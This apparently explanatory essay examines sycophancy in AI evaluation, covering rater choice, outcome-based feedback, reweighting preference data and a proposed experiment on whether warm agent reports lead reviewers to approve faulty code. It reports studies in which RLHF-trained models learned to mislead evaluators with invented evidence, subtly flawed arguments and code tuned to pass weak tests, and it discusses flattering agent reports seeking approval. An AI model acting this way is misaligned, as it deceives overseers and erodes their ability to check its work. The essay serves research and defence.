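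Klem and Peters suspect that companies give their consumer products extra instructions to be warm and supportive, but they can't identify the cause from their study. GPT-4o scored all the measures except the paired disputes, and it may have counted some appropriate kindness as sycophancy. The differences are still large enough that evaluators who want to know what users experience should collect replies from the product itself, even though automating a website is slower and a redesign can interrupt the work. According to a review that Klem and Peters cite, 96% of 113 sycophancy studies relied mainly on programming interfaces instead.

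### Observers and experts as raters

Outside raters should be harder to flatter than users, and switching to experts would change many labels. Wu notes that the researchers behind HH-RLHF agreed with their crowd workers on only about 63% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. Hosking and colleagues also found errors that crowd workers had missed, though this may be due more to extra time and care than to distance from the user. Neither result shows whether experts would choose fewer empty, affirming replies.

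Experts are expensive, and they can't tell whether a reply comforted the person who needed it. It makes sense for users to judge whether they felt heard and for experts to judge whether the claims and advice were sound. Developers should examine replies that users love but experts reject, rather than average the two scores, because flattery is most likely to succeed in these cases.

### Ratings after the outcome

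Users could also rate advice once they know how it turned out. Anderson and colleagues propose measuring regret, clarity and progress towards a person's goals, and judging series of conversations instead of single replies. A month after the quarrel, a developer could ask the user whether they had apologised, whether Dana was speaking to them and what they now thought of the advice.

A single answer would be hard to interpret, because the outcome depends on how forgiving Dana is as well as on how good the advice was. Randomly assigning users to two versions of a chatbot evens out such differences on average, but a developer would need about 900 answers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in regret from 20% to 15%. If one in five users answered the survey, that would mean contacting about 4,500 users per version. People who regret the advice may also be more or less likely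 than others to answer.

Anderson and colleagues explain that training on such outcomes is difficult because the signal arrives late and rarely, and because it is unclear which of many replies deserves credit. Training therefore tends to follow whatever feedback is plentiful, such as immediate approval.

In hindsight-based feedback, raters see what followed from a reply before they score it, and the developer trains the reward model on those scores. Since real consequences take weeks to appear, a language model could simulate them. The simulator's mistakes would then affect the scores. For example, a simulator that tends to predict pleasing outcomes might predict that Dana will admire the user's honesty, which would lead raters to reward the flattery. To find such mistakes, developers could compare a sample of the predictions with what real users later reported.

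*When AI Gives Advice* had experts rank the replies while imagining that the person followed the advice consistently for the next few months. This draws attention to consequences without requiring follow-up, but the rankings are forecasts rather than measured outcomes.

### Rebalancing the data

Developers can also correct the preference data after collecting it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking the data separately by the validity of the claim, the user's openness and the subject, then changing the weights where raters favoured agreement with claims that needed correcting. Suppose raters chose the more agreeable reply in 600 of 1,000 pairs about invalid claims. Weighting each of those choices by two-thirds would make them count as 400, equal to the 400 choices of the less agreeable reply.

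Reweighting removes the average lean towards agreement, but it doesn't identify which of the 600 choices were mistakes. In some pairs, the more agreeable reply may have been a tactful correction and the other a rude one. Heavy reweighting could also teach a chatbot to challenge people who are right, so developers need to track that error as well as agreement with people who are wrong.

Adding new comparison pairs can teach a reward model more than changing weights. A developer could pair a warm correction with an equally warm endorsement of the same false claim and mark the correction as better. The developer could also pair responses that differ only in tone and mark them as ties, which would teach the reward model to ignore tone. Both steps depend on accurate labels and on rewrites that don't introduce unintended differences.

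A reward model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether rebalancing has worked. When Wu randomly reversed 10% of the labels used to train a small reward model, its accuracy on new pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing 30% of the labels did far more damage when they belonged to close comparisons than when they belonged to clear ones. Developers should therefore test the reward model on messages that contain known false claims, where a tendency to favour agreement would be visible.

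### Approving an agent's work

Some people oversee AI by approving an agent's actions or checking its finished work, and never rate a reply. An agent is a model that carries out tasks, such as editing code or sending messages. An agent's report that begins "Great idea to simplify the login page!" and ends "All sorted" combines low-content validation with a request for approval.

Reviewers often give agents' actions little attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 software developers, found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers stepped in mostly to correct a misunderstood task, not to stop a risky action. A friendly report might matter more to someone who reads little else, but these results concern attention, not tone.

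Older experiments show that training can make wrong work more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more for correct verdicts. RLHF raised their approval of the models' work by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved its accuracy.

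| Task and source of the reward | Wrong verdicts before RLHF | Wrong verdicts after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of earlier answers | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Each reading question had two possible answers, so evaluators in the first row ended up doing worse than guessing. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to make consistent arguments with subtle flaws. Their programs passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write, but failed harder ones.

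Arguments, rather than compliments, misled Wen and colleagues' evaluators. Removing warmth from a report would not protect a reviewer from invented evidence. Extra time, independent tests and access to the sources would help more.

Two experiments varied tone directly and got different results. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions with four possible answers each. A chatbot answered three correctly and three incorrectly. Half the participants saw neutral answers, and the rest saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" Participants could check anything online.

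When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant agreed with it were about twice as high with the warm version, though the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.9. Warmth did not significantly reduce accuracy, perhaps because many people who rejected the chatbot's answer chose another wrong one. The estimated effect on agreement was almost as large when the chatbot was right, but narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may therefore make people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether or not it is right, rather than worse at noticing its errors.

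Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answers. Checking depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none.

In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), the same researchers asked 407 people whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for a fictional flood barrier. An assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The warm version, which praised participants' questions and used emojis, was less persuasive than the neutral version. It lowered confidence in the experts by about 7 fewer points on a 100-point scale. This difference largely disappeared when the warm assistant also tailored its explanations to the participant's work or hobbies.

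Tone made no detectable difference to the decisions themselves. In every group, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget changed their minds. The arguments clearly influenced people, but with only about 100 people per group, the study could have missed a modest effect of praise. The decision also had no real consequences, and the assistant was not asking anyone to approve its own work.

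None of these studies varied the tone of an agent's report about its own work, or tested people who review agents for safety. We therefore don't know whether a reassuring report would lead such reviewers to overlook a fault.

### A worked protocol

A company could begin to fill this gap with a small experiment on its own reviewers, for example to test whether warm reports make them approve faulty code.

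1. Collect 120 finished coding tasks. Half are sound, and each of the others contains a planted fault that a careful reviewer could find in five minutes.
2. Write a neutral and a warm report for each task. Both list the same changes, tests and warnings, but the warm one also thanks the reviewer and praises the request. Two people who don't know the purpose check that the facts match.
3. Recruit 60 reviewers and give each of them 24 tasks, 12 sound and 12 faulty. Half of each kind come with a warm report. Nobody sees the same task twice, and every task gets six reviews with each report.
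4. Ask reviewers to approve the work or send it back, and record whether they opened the code.

Each reviewer sees reports in both tones, so differences between careful and careless reviewers largely cancel out. The design produces 720 reviews of faulty work, 360 with each tone, and takes about 120 hours of reviewing. The main result is the share of faulty work that reviewers approve when the report is warm, minus the share they approve when it is neutral. If reviewers approve about 40% of faulty work overall, the experiment has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 percentage points.

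Before collecting any data, the company decides how large an increase in faulty approvals it would tolerate. With a limit of 10 points, the rule could be as follows.

| 95% confidence interval for the difference | Decision |
|---|---|
| Entirely below 10 points | Keep the warm reports |
| Entirely above zero, and reaches 10 points or more | Switch to neutral reports |
| Includes both zero and 10 points | Collect more reviews |

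Reviews by the same person or of the same task are not independent, so the analyst should calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling both reviewers and tasks. A simpler calculation is close enough for illustration. If reviewers approve 169 of the 360 faulty tasks with warm reports and 133 of the 360 with neutral ones, the difference is 10 percentage points, with an interval from about 3 to 17, which meets the rule for switching.

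The company should also check how the switch would affect approval of sound work. Suppose reviewers approve 85% of sound tasks when reports are warm and 80% when they are neutral, and one real task in ten is faulty. For every 1,000 tasks, reviewers with neutral reports would approve about 10 fewer faulty tasks and send 45 more sound ones back for a second look. The switch is worthwhile if a missed fault costs the company more than four and a half times as much as an unnecessary second look.
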